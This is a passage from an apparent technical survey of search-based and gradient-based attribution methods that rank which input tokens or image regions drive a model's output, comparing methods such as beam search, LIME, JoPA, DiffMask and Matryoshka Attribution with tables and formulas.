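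Zhou and Shah tested beam search with a width of 100 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained further to recognise positive and negative reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
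| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search scored best on both parts of the target. Zhou and Shah suggest that one explanation could therefore be optimal for both, but a search that optimises only sufficiency might still score better on it, as it does for "great superb film".

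A method that searches for the best score on a metric ought to beat other methods on that metric, so its running time is more informative than its score. On a single desktop graphics card, beam search at width 1, the simplest version, reached a difference of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per review. LIME, the best of the computed attributions, reached 0.649 in 4.75 seconds, more than ten times as long. Increasing the beam width to 100 added only 0.023 and took 4.37 seconds. The search therefore isn't too hard for sentences of this length.

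For metrics that aren't additive, Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a complete ranking and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local optimum. They leave this to future work.

### Searching for the best set

Hase and colleagues searched for sets of words, with a separate mask for each budget. Their searches compare complete masks instead of building up a ranking. There are about $10^{16}$ possible masks for choosing 12 tokens from a passage of 120.

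Random search, the simplest of their methods, draws masks of the right size, scores each one on the metric, and keeps the best.

Taylor search starts from a random mask and uses a gradient to predict how the score would change if it swapped a kept word for a removed one. It makes the swap with the best predicted score and repeats, keeping a small beam of alternatives. The idea comes from a method for attacking text classifiers.

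Ordered search uses a quarter of its model passes to run LIME. It then tries masks in order of their total LIME weight, starting with the mask LIME would choose, and keeps the one that scores best. It can correct LIME's mistakes, but only if a better mask is near the top of this order.

Parallel local search runs ten searches, each starting from a different random mask and using a tenth of the passes. Each search proposes a swap and accepts it only if the score improves. If any of the ten has already tried the proposed mask, the search keeps swapping words until it reaches a new one, which avoids using passes on repeats. Hase and colleagues also tried simulated annealing but preferred to accept only improvements.

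They compared these methods with LIME, integrated gradients, a gradient search over relaxed masks, and Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. They used six text classification datasets, with ten BERT classifiers per dataset that differed only in their random seed, and 500 test inputs. Every method was limited to about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. This limit matters because a search can often reach a higher score with more passes.

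The differences are largest on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The searches could remove words from the passage but not from the question. Scores are in percentage points.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 72.8 | −1.2 |
| Random search | 55.8 | −0.6 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 2.2 |
| Ordered search | 51.6 | 0.1 |
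| Taylor search | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| Gradient search | 30.0 | 5.1 |
| Anchors | 29.9 | 12.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 | 20.8 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search across the datasets, and random search beat several more sophisticated methods. Much of the advantage of searching therefore seems to come from checking candidates on the metric, and less from how they are proposed. Taylor search may do badly because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a mask, while a swap removes one word completely and restores another.

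The performance of random search depends on the length of the text. The next table gives comprehensiveness for the five datasets in the main comparison.

| Dataset | Average document length | Parallel local search | Random search | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| FEVER | 279 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 33.9 |
| MultiRC | 315 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
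| Evidence Inference | 482 | 56.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 |

On SNLI's short texts, trying a thousand random masks works nearly as well as a guided search. On the three datasets with the longest documents, LIME overtakes random search. LIME uses every sample to refine its estimate for every word, whereas random search discards a sample unless it is the best so far. Parallel local search scores highest on every dataset, but its lead over LIME on MultiRC is only 0.2 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 5 points.

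LIME looks weaker on sufficiency, where random search beat it on all five datasets. All of these figures are for classifiers trained in the usual way, without examples of text with most of its words missing.

### Explaining a whole generated answer

A classifier returns one label, but a chatbot writes a sequence of tokens. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, explain the whole sequence at once. Their method, which an early version of the paper called XPrompt, looks for the $k$ prompt tokens whose joint removal makes the original answer $y$ least likely:

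$$\max_{|r|=k}\ p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus r),\qquad p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{S}p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $S$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The objective is comprehensiveness at a single budget, using the probability of the answer instead of the probability of a label.

JoPA removes tokens jointly because some tokens are redundant given others. In Chang and colleagues' example, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", the model can infer either noun from the other, so a method that removes one token at a time would rank "his" highest.

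JoPA first computes gradients once on the full prompt, which gives each token a magnitude $g_i$, and masks the $k$ tokens with the largest magnitudes. It then repeatedly draws one unmasked token and one masked token at random, favouring large $g_i$ in both draws, and swaps them. JoPA keeps the swap if it makes the original answer less likely and undoes it otherwise. Each swap requires one forward pass and no further gradients.

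Chang and colleagues argue that, given enough swaps, this procedure reaches a local optimum, a set that no single swap can improve. A local optimum can still be far from the best set. Suppose removing "doctor" or "patient" alone lowers the answer's probability by 0.01 but removing both lowers it by 0.45, while "Write" and "story" contribute 0.05 each. A search that starts with "Write" and "story" has a score of 0.10. Swapping either word for "doctor" or "patient" reduces the score to 0.06, so the search rejects the swap and never reaches the pair that scores 0.45. Such a start is plausible when the gradient chooses it, because the gradient measures the effect of changing each token while all the others are still present. Parallel local search can get stuck in the same way, but its ten random starts give it more chances to avoid this.

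Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on two open chat models from 2023, LLaMA-2 7B and Vicuna 7B, using 110 prompts from each of three datasets. They masked three tokens per prompt and measured the ratio of the answer's probability with the mask to its probability without it, adjusted for the answer's length. A lower ratio is better. Captum, which appears in the LLaMA-2 results below, is a software library that scores tokens by removing them one at a time.

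| Prompts | Random tokens | Captum | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| News | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Mental health questions | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.701 |

JoPA had the lowest ratio on every dataset for both models. Its improvement over Captum was large only for news prompts on LLaMA-2, and was between 0.03 and 0.07 in the other five comparisons. The baseline in the random column masks three randomly chosen tokens, so it is much easier to beat than Hase and colleagues' random search, which tries alternatives and keeps the best.

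JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for Captum. Most of that gap must come from how the software works, because removing each token of a 50-token prompt once takes only 51 forward passes, including one for the full prompt, and even a modest number of JoPA's swaps takes at least as many. Chang and colleagues say Captum takes this long because it repeatedly generates new output.

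### Deleting tokens from a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a search can rank the tokens of that reasoning too. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) do this with a method they call greedy pruning. They start with the complete chain and, at each step, test the deletion of every remaining token, then delete the one whose removal leaves the likelihood highest. Tokens deleted later rank as more important.

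It resembles beam search at width 1 but ranks the tokens from least to most important. For "great superb film", it deletes *superb* first, leaving a confidence of 0.92, and then *film*, leaving 0.88. The order of importance is therefore *great*, *film*, *superb*, which is the best possible order for sufficiency.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür compare two objectives. With $Q$ for the question, $R_K$ for the tokens still in the chain and $A$ for the answer, they are

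$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}=\log P(A\mid Q,R_K)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=\log P(R_K,A\mid Q)$$

The answer-only objective measures whether the remaining reasoning still supports the answer. The joint objective also measures how probable the remaining reasoning is as text. A token can therefore be removed early under the joint objective because it was hard to predict, even if the answer partly depended on it.

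On grade-school maths problems, the joint objective kept equations and mathematical symbols longest and removed pronouns and other references early. The answer-only objective gave a similar but weaker pattern. Weaker models learned more from chains shortened with the joint objective than from chains shortened with the answer-only objective. The models trained on the joint objective's chains also did better than models trained on equally short chains from four other methods, including one that used importance labels from GPT-4.

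Singh and Hakkani-Tür also found that a token's importance changes as the search deletes other tokens. They predicted each round of deletions from likelihoods computed on the full chain and from likelihoods recomputed on the shortened chain. The recomputed likelihoods were better predictors throughout, with the widest gap at intermediate lengths. Methods such as occlusion, which score every token once on the full text, miss these changes.

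The ranks measure how sensitive the scoring model's likelihood is to deletions. Singh and Hakkani-Tür don't present them as faithful or causal explanations of the model's internal computation. When they used the weaker LLaMA-2 7B to prune chains that Qwen2.5 7B had written, different kinds of tokens survived and the training results got worse.

### When greedy choices are good enough

Greedy methods commit to one choice at a time, so it is natural to ask how far they can fall short of the best set. There is a guarantee if the objective is *submodular*, which means that adding an item helps less when more items are already there. For a set function $F$,

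$$F(S\cup\{a\})-F(S)\ \ge\ F(T\cup\{a\})-F(T)\quad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T \text{ and } a\notin T$$

Suppose that $F$ is also zero for the empty set and monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers it. Then choosing $k$ items greedily achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value possible with $k$ items. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978.

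Text can easily break both conditions. Let $F$ be the drop in confidence after removing a set of words from "great superb film". Removing *superb* adds 0.03 to the drop if *great* is still there but 0.40 if *great* is gone, so the returns increase. Removing *great* after *film* reduces the drop from 0.10 to 0.09, so $F$ isn't monotone. A greedy search for two words picks *film* and *great*, for a drop of 0.09 out of a possible 0.45, or 20%.

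Redundant words have diminishing returns when a search adds them and increasing returns when it removes them. Starting from an empty input, for example, adding *great* raises the confidence by 0.38, but then adding *superb* lowers it by 0.03. If a model's output is submodular in the words kept, the drop in that output must have increasing returns in the words removed. Both can be submodular only if each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other words. The 63% guarantee therefore does not hold in general for an objective that combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

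The most developed work on greedy selection is on images. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into regions, 49 by default, and ranks them with a method called LiMA. Its objective gives higher scores to regions that preserve the model's representation of the target when kept and disrupt it when removed. Two further terms, with much smaller weights, favour confident predictions and a varied selection. An earlier conference paper framed the task as submodular subset selection, but *Less is More* doesn't assume that the objective is submodular or monotone, and it justifies the search by its results instead of by a guarantee.

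To save time, LiMA fills the ranking from both ends. In each round it tests all the remaining regions and puts the best one at the front. It also retests the eight lowest-scoring regions and puts the worst one at the back. Ranking 49 regions this way takes 805 evaluations of the objective, compared with 1,225 for an ordinary greedy search. Chen and colleagues report average improvements over earlier methods of 36.3% in insertion score and 39.6% in deletion score.

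They also looked for signs that regions interact by counting the steps along the insertion curve that changed the model's response by more than 0.5. Such jumps were more common in larger models or models with more training data, and large drops were more common when the model had misclassified the image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single powerful region can also cause a jump, so this is only weak evidence that greedy search is harder on larger models.

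### Better starting points

A greedy search may never recover from poor early choices, so one remedy is to search for the first few items jointly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways of doing this for images.

CoPAIR groups neighbouring regions into larger blocks and scores each block. It then tests all pairs among the most promising blocks and starts from the best pair, or from a single block if that is nearly as good and scores well enough by itself. Blocks can include useless regions, so CoPAIR orders the regions inside its selection and keeps only enough to reach 80% of the selection's score. The other regions go back into the pool, and an ordinary greedy search completes the ranking. Testing pairs would solve the "great superb film" example, because a search that compared pairs of words for removal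 would find *great* and *superb* immediately.

TRACE searches directly for a mask with exactly $k$ of the $n$ regions. It draws many random masks, scores them, and keeps a top fraction. It then adjusts the sampling so that regions common among the best masks come up more often. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of the best masks that include region $i$, the target for that region's sampling rate is

$$\tilde{p}_i=(1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_i+\lambda\,\frac{k}{n}$$

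The second term gives every region some chance of being selected again, so a few unlucky early draws don't eliminate it. After several rounds, TRACE returns the best mask it has found, which can serve as the explanation or as the start of a full ranking. It learns from all the good masks, while Hase and colleagues' random search only keeps the best one.

In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model that reads images and text wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a picture. Starting the greedy search from TRACE's mask raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. In tests on two such models, a single intervention with the TRACE mask corrected 94.4% and 96.0% of the wrong answers targeted for repair. Gains from a better starting point imply that plain greedy search had been missing better rankings. Gu and colleagues call the greedy ordering "provably high-quality", but Chen and colleagues'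 description of their own objective doesn't support that claim.

All of this evidence comes from models that process images. TRACE needs only masks and a score, so it would work on tokens without changes. CoPAIR would need a substitute for neighbouring regions, perhaps phrases or sentences. But a long prompt has far more tokens than the 64 regions Gu and colleagues used, and related words can be far apart.

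### How the cost grows

The number of model calls depends on whether a method tries every remaining token at each step. The table shows how many inputs the model must process to optimise a single quantity such as comprehensiveness, if no results are reused.

| Method | 20 tokens | 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 21 | 251 |
| Beam search, width 1 | 210 | 31,375 |
| Beam search, width 100 | 17,500 | 3.1 million |
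| Greedy pruning of 30% of tokens | 105 | 15,975 |
| Parallel local search, one budget | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of model runs needed for beam search and greedy pruning grows with the square of the text's length. Zhou and Shah's target roughly doubles the number for beam search, because it requires one run without the top words and another with only those words. Each run also takes longer on a longer text. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed about 20 hours on eight H100 graphics cards to remove 30% of the tokens from 8,000 chains averaging about 250 tokens, or 72 seconds per chain on one card. They consider the method practical up to about 500 tokens.

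Parallel local search and JoPA use a fixed number of passes, so their compute grows only because each pass takes longer. However, they search long prompts less thoroughly. With three masked tokens, a prompt of 50 tokens allows 141 possible swaps and a prompt of 1,000 tokens allows 2,991, so a fixed number of tries covers a much smaller share of them. PhaseWin, an image method that Gu and colleagues build on, needs compute in proportion to the number of regions, but it performs worse than greedy search on some images.

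Methods with the same limit on passes can also take different amounts of time. With a limit of 1,000 passes, 500 explanations at one budget on Hase and colleagues' longest documents took 2.5 hours with LIME, 5 hours with parallel local search and 17 hours with Anchors. The plain gradient method took 2.5 minutes.

An approximation that takes little compute could reduce the number of exact evaluations. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network on 200 maths problems to predict, from the model's attention weights alone, the likelihood after each deletion. On 1,000 new problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values. A search could use such predictions to shortlist deletions and run the full model only on the shortlist, although they haven't tested this.

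Scoring sentences instead of tokens also saves calls. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 to 60 calls to rank the sentences of a source text by how much they contributed to a model's answer to a question. The method estimates each sentence's weight and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each round it draws a plausible set of weights from these estimates, gives the model only the sentences whose weights are positive, and updates the estimates according to how probable the original answer remains. With 40 calls on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, removing the top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's average log-probability by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for SHAP, also with 40 calls. On news summaries the two methods were almost equal, at 0.400 and 0.398.

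These savings depend on a linear model, which has no term for two sentences that repeat the same fact. Pan and colleagues report that correlations between the estimated weights can reveal such pairs, but the ranking gives each sentence a single score.

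## Learning masks by gradient descent

In a search over whole tokens, each model run tests one mask. A gradient provides more information, because one backward pass estimates how the output would respond to a small change in each token's weight. A mask of zeros and ones can't change by a small amount, so mask-learning methods allow values in between, adjust them by gradient descent, and convert the result into a set or ranking of tokens.

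### Relaxing the mask

With text, a relaxed mask mixes each token's embedding $x_i$ with a neutral baseline vector $b$:

$$\hat{x}_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,b,\qquad m_i\in[0,1]$$

A weight of 0.3, for example, gives the model a vector that is 30% token and 70% baseline. The output now varies smoothly with the mask weights, so it has a gradient with respect to them.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, developed this approach for image classifiers, mostly with masks that blur each pixel by a varying amount. They set two problems. One looks for a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, and the other for a small region that is enough to preserve it:

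$$\min_m\ \lambda\sum_i(1-m_i)+f(m)\qquad\qquad \min_m\ \lambda\sum_i m_i-f(m)$$

Here $f(m)$ is the model's confidence on the masked image and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of mask. These objectives are relaxed versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with a penalty on mask size. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 gradient steps per image.

With a zero baseline, a single gradient step from a full mask would reproduce input-times-gradient, an older attribution rule, because the derivative of the output with respect to $m_i$ is $x_i\cdot\partial f/\partial x_i$. Later steps recompute the gradient on a partly masked input, so they can capture effects that appear only when other parts are missing.

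Gradient descent also found masks that fooled the classifier without hiding the object. One mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. Another was supposed to delete a pole but put sharp artefacts in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks harder to find by learning a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarging it, penalising differences between neighbouring cells, and shifting the image slightly at each step. The smoothness penalty doesn't suit text, where a single important word can stand between two unimportant ones. A mask over a sentence has far fewer weights to exploit than one over an image, but half a word mixed with half a baseline is still an input that never occurred in training.

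### Sampling masks with Gumbel-softmax and hard-concrete gates

The metrics allow only whole words, but a penalty on the sum of the weights doesn't enforce this. Keeping ten words at one-tenth strength incurs the same penalty as keeping one word in full, and the model may still get most of the content of all ten.

One remedy is to make the mask random. Each token has a score $\theta_i$ and is kept with probability $p_i=\sigma(\theta_i)$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The search then optimises the average result over random masks. Each mask contains only zeros and ones, but the average changes smoothly with the probabilities.

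The derivative of the average confidence with respect to a word's probability of being present is the average effect of adding that word. For the invented "great superb film" classifier, if the other words are always present, the derivatives equal the occlusion scores and *film* ranks first. If every word is present half the time, the derivatives are 0.210 for *great*, 0.190 for *superb* and 0.045 for *film*. *Great* now ranks first because *superb* is often missing and can't make up for the absence of *great*.

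Averaging over all masks is possible for three words but not for a paragraph, so the search has to sample. A coin flip has no useful gradient, however. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces it with a formula in which all the randomness comes from a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$z_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i+\log\frac{u}{1-u}}{T}\right)$$

The lower the temperature $T$, the closer the sample is to 0 or 1. With $\theta_i=0$ and $u=0.6$, the weight is 0.60 at $T=1$ and 0.98 at $T=0.1$. To give the model a completely hard mask, a program can round $z_i$ before running the model and use the unrounded value to compute the gradient.

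The hard-concrete distribution, which Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma introduced in 2018, stretches the sample slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips it to that range. For example, it might turn $z_i$ into $1.2z_i-0.1$ before clipping, so that a sample of 0.05 becomes exactly 0 and a sample of 0.95 becomes exactly 1, while values in the middle still carry a gradient. The probability that a weight isn't zero also has a simple formula, so the penalty can be the expected number of tokens kept, which is ten times as large for ten tokens at one-tenth strength as for one whole token.

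De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, built a method called DiffMask on hard-concrete gates. It minimises the number of tokens kept, subject to a limit on how far the output may move:

$$\min\ \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i\neq 0]\quad\text{such that}\quad D(y\,\|\,\hat{y})\le\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's outputs on the full and masked text, and $D$ measures their difference. The optimiser raises the penalty for breaking the limit while the outputs are too far apart and lowers it once they are close enough. A researcher therefore chooses an acceptable change in the output, which is easier to interpret than a penalty per token. DiffMask also learns the baseline vector $b$, because a vector of zeros may itself be a meaningful input to the model.

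De Cao and colleagues tested the relaxation on a small sentiment classifier, where they could find the best masks by exact search. When they used it to optimise a separate mask for each sentence, it found the optimum for 33% of sentences. Measured against the optimal masks, its F1 score was 81% (F1 balances wrongly kept tokens against missed ones). REINFORCE, an alternative that samples hard masks and makes the successful ones more likely, did worse. It found the optimum for 9% of sentences and had an F1 score of 74%.

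### The cost of going back to a hard mask

The last step turns the learned scores into a definite selection. This can lose quality even if every sampled mask was hard, because the scores describe what works on average, while the metric is computed on one particular mask. In the "great superb film" example, the derivatives at one half rank *great* and *superb* highest. Keeping those two words gives a confidence of 0.85, but keeping *great* and *film* gives 0.92.

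The gradient search that Hase and colleagues tested shows how large the shortfall can be. It samples discrete masks with Gumbel-softmax, raises the probability of the original label, and penalises the squared difference between the expected number of kept tokens and a target of 5% of the text. The table compares its sufficiency, in percentage points (lower is better), with that of two of the searches over whole tokens.

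| Dataset | Gradient search | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| BoolQ | 5.1 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| FEVER | 0.7 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| MultiRC | −0.1 | −7.4 | −10.2 |
| Evidence Inference | −10.6 | −17.1 | −20.8 |

On SNLI, the model's confidence falls by an average of 17.6 points with the selections from gradient search, but rises by 1.7 with those from parallel local search. Random search also beats gradient search on all five datasets when both are limited to the same number of model passes.

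Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since the model saw only discrete masks during the search. The target of 5% is a poor match for a test that also keeps 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Each update uses a single sampled mask, so the gradients are noisy. Each update also needs a backward pass, which counts against the limit, so gradient search tries about half as many masks. Hase and colleagues tuned its settings on BoolQ, where the gap is much smaller than on SNLI. Gradient search took 10 hours to explain 500 of the longest documents at one budget, twice as long as parallel local search, partly because the program didn't process masks in batches.

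### Matryoshka Attribution

Penalties and targets tie a learned mask to roughly one size, so getting several sizes requires training several masks. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) avoids this by training one set of scores on all sizes. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because each selection contains all the smaller ones.

The method scores $N$ components, which can be input tokens or parts of the model's internal computation. Each example also needs a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with different names, to supply the replacement values.

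1. Start with a score $s_i=0$ for every component.
2. Pick an example, and draw a budget $k$ at random from 1 to $N-1$.
3. Find the constant $c_k$ that makes the weights $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$ add up to exactly $k$.
4. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its normal value (with weight $\alpha_i$) and its value on the contrasting input (with weight $1-\alpha_i$).
5. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the output moves towards the normal behaviour, and go back to step 2.

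Step 3 is the sigmoid top-k mask. For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 at a budget of one, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 at a budget of two. Every weight rises with the budget, but their order never changes. The method needs no sparsity penalty because the weights sum to the budget at each step, and it needs no random gates because the weights stay soft throughout training.

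The objective is the average loss over all budgets:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_k\Bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(\sigma(s+c_k))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This is close to a relaxed version of sufficiency averaged over every stopping point. The result is a single ranking, which is less flexible than a separate mask for each budget.

Arora and colleagues mostly use the method to rank internal components, such as attention heads, and they learn one set of scores for a whole task rather than one per prompt. They tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which evaluates methods for finding the components of a language model responsible for a behaviour. In the benchmark's coarser setting, the entire input counts as one component. The same training steps would work on the tokens of a single prompt, but the benchmark result doesn't show how well.

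Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The test uses hard masks, so the ranking still works after the soft weights are converted. Each mask keeps a top-ranked share of the components, from 0.1% to 100%, and the test measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct next token to the one that fits the contrasting input. A value of 1 means the preference is as strong as in the full model, and the final score is the area under the curve of these values. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected components often produce a much stronger preference than the full model does. The metric favours components that push the answer in the right direction over those that reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. Training maximises the same preference, which partly explains the high score.

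Arora and colleagues criticise the benchmark's score because it has no upper limit and large selections dominate the area under the curve. They propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the correct token still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small selections. On this measure, their method was the best or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the kind of component. When they drew small budgets more often, it came out ahead, but its benchmark score fell somewhat.

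They also trained older kinds of mask, including hard-concrete masks, at many sizes. This took about 50 times as much computation and gave worse results. But the selections at different sizes were nearly nested, which suggests that ranking these components in a single order loses little. Selections of words in a prompt could be less neatly nested when some of the words are redundant.

### What the first training step computes

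Matryoshka Attribution has an exact connection to the gradient methods it competes with. Let $h_i$ be a component's normal value and $h_i'$ its value on the contrasting input. Raising its weight changes the loss at the rate

$$g_i=(h_i-h_i')\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}$$

This is input-times-gradient, measured from the contrasting input instead of from zero. The method adjusts scores, though, and the weights always have to add up to $k$. If one score rises, $c_k$ must fall, which slightly lowers the weight of every component. The chain rule takes both effects into account:

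$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,(g_i-\bar{g}),\qquad \bar{g}=\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)\,g_j}{\sum_j\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

The gradient is therefore *centred* input-times-gradient, in which a component gains only if it helps more than average. At the first step all the weights equal $k/N$, so $\bar{g}$ is a plain average and the factor in front is the same for every component. In later steps that factor is largest for weights near one half, so training concentrates on components near the boundary of the selection, where the order is least settled.

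The second result averages the first step over the random budgets. Write $t=k/N$ for the common weight. Each budget contributes $t(1-t)\,(g_i(t)-\bar{g}(t))$, and $t$ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. After one step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i]\approx-\frac{\eta}{6}\Bigl(\text{IG}_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\text{IG}_j\Bigr),\qquad \text{IG}_i=\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,g_i(t)\,dt$$

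The minus sign appears because $g_i$ measures the effect on the loss. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Integrated gradients add up the same quantities along a line, and each random budget here samples one point on that line. The factor $6t(1-t)$ gives more weight to the middle of the line. Arora and colleagues show that another distribution of budgets removes this factor and gives a centred version of ordinary integrated gradients. When the components are input embeddings, the line is the same one that integrated gradients use. For internal components, it is straight only in the mask weights, because the values of later components change as earlier ones change.

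In the three-word example, we assume that the confidence at partial weights is the average over random masks that keep each word with a probability equal to its weight, and that training maximises this confidence. The table gives the average effect of each word at the two possible budgets.

| Word | Budget one (weights of 1/3) | Budget two (weights of 2/3) | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
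| great | 0.266 | 0.156 | 0.211 | 0.062 |
| superb | 0.246 | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.042 |
| film | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.046 | −0.103 |

The expected first step ranks the words *great*, *superb*, *film*. Later steps can adjust this ranking to the weights already learned, which integrated gradients can't do. Once *great* has a weight close to 1, adding *film* helps more than adding *superb*, so the gradient starts to favour *film*. The scores can then move towards *great*, *film*, *superb*, which is the best order for sufficiency.

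The equality holds for plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that Arora and colleagues use, divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant. If that constant is tiny, the first step depends only on the sign of $g_i-\bar{g}$, so the scores of *great* and *superb* would rise by the same amount. Arora and colleagues therefore used a larger constant when they scored fine-grained components. They also argue that an impossibility theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues about integrated gradients does not apply to their method, because the trained scores no longer satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

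### Explainers trained once

These methods learn scores for a single input or a single task. Another approach trains a separate network, called an explainer, to predict the attribution for any input. Training the explainer takes a lot of compute, but each explanation afterwards needs only one pass through it.

De Cao and colleagues had a further reason for training one. They argue that searching for the smallest sufficient set of tokens suffers from *hindsight bias*, because it discards tokens that turn out to be removable even if the model had to read them to reach its answer. They trained a small model to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. Exact search explains a "yes" with a single 8, since that digit alone produces the same answer, even though the model must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

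The trained version of DiffMask uses the model's hidden states, the vectors computed at each layer, to predict which input tokens can be removed. Given only the first layer's embeddings, it can't identify which digits the question is about, so it keeps them all. After the next layer, it keeps exactly the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues also tested attribution to the hidden states, for which they had worked out the correct answer. DiffMask's average divergence from that answer was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both exact search and integrated gradients.

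This difference comes from making the explainer choose masks from partial information, consistently across many inputs, and not from the gradient. On a question about where an American football team had practised, the version of DiffMask that optimised a mask for one input gave the same kind of uninformative selection as exact search. On a 24-layer model, the explainer's masks also showed that roughly layers 13 to 16 were needed to rule out an irrelevant hotel name.

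Hase and colleagues reply that if the best solution to a problem is unsatisfactory, the objective is at fault, not the search. A single 8 really is sufficient. If we want the tokens that the model used, we should define "used" and search for those. That seems right, and DiffMask can be read as offering one such definition: a token is unused at a layer if the hidden states up to that layer are enough to tell that it can be removed. But an explainer that takes hidden states as input may also learn the predicted label from them, and could then select tokens that signal the label instead of those that led to it.

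Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer directly on insertion and deletion scores for image classifiers. The obstacle is sorting, because a small change in one attribution usually leaves the order as it was, and then suddenly swaps two regions. Their solution, the Gumbel-Sinkhorn method, makes the sort gradual:

1. Compare every region's attribution $a_i$ with every target value $p_j$, where the targets fall evenly from 1 for the top rank to $1/N$ for the bottom. The match is $-(a_i-p_j)^2$.
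2. Add random noise and divide by a temperature.
3. Turn the matches into positive numbers, and rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1.

The result is a set of weights that measure how far each region belongs to each rank. For two regions with attributions of 0.9 and 0.6 and no noise, the first region's weight at the top rank is 0.54 at a temperature of 1 and 0.95 at a temperature of 0.05. Adding up each region's weights for the top $k$ ranks gives a soft mask. The classifier's confidence on a series of these masks gives soft insertion and deletion scores that have gradients.

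To stop the explainer from exploiting individual pixels, Schinagl and colleagues rank the cells of a grid whose size and position change randomly during training, and penalise isolated peaks. The soft sort would work just as well on token scores, but text would need a safeguard other than the grid.

### Testing DeepFaith's theorem

DeepFaith trains its explainer towards an attribution that is supposed to be optimal on ten metrics at once. The theorem behind it starts from a fixed measure of correlation and a fixed measure $\Delta(A)$ of how much the output changes when the tokens in $A$ are removed. For each input, it supposes that one vector of scores $s^*$ gives the highest possible correlation between

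$$\Bigl(\sum_{j\in A_1}s_j,\ \dots,\ \sum_{j\in A_M}s_j\Bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\bigl(\Delta(A_1),\dots,\Delta(A_M)\bigr)$$

for every possible collection of subsets $A_1,\dots,A_M$. A collection may contain just two subsets, so Guo and colleagues can conclude that

$$\sum_{j\in A}s^*_j\ \ge\ \sum_{j\in B}s^*_j\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta(A)\ \ge\ \Delta(B)$$

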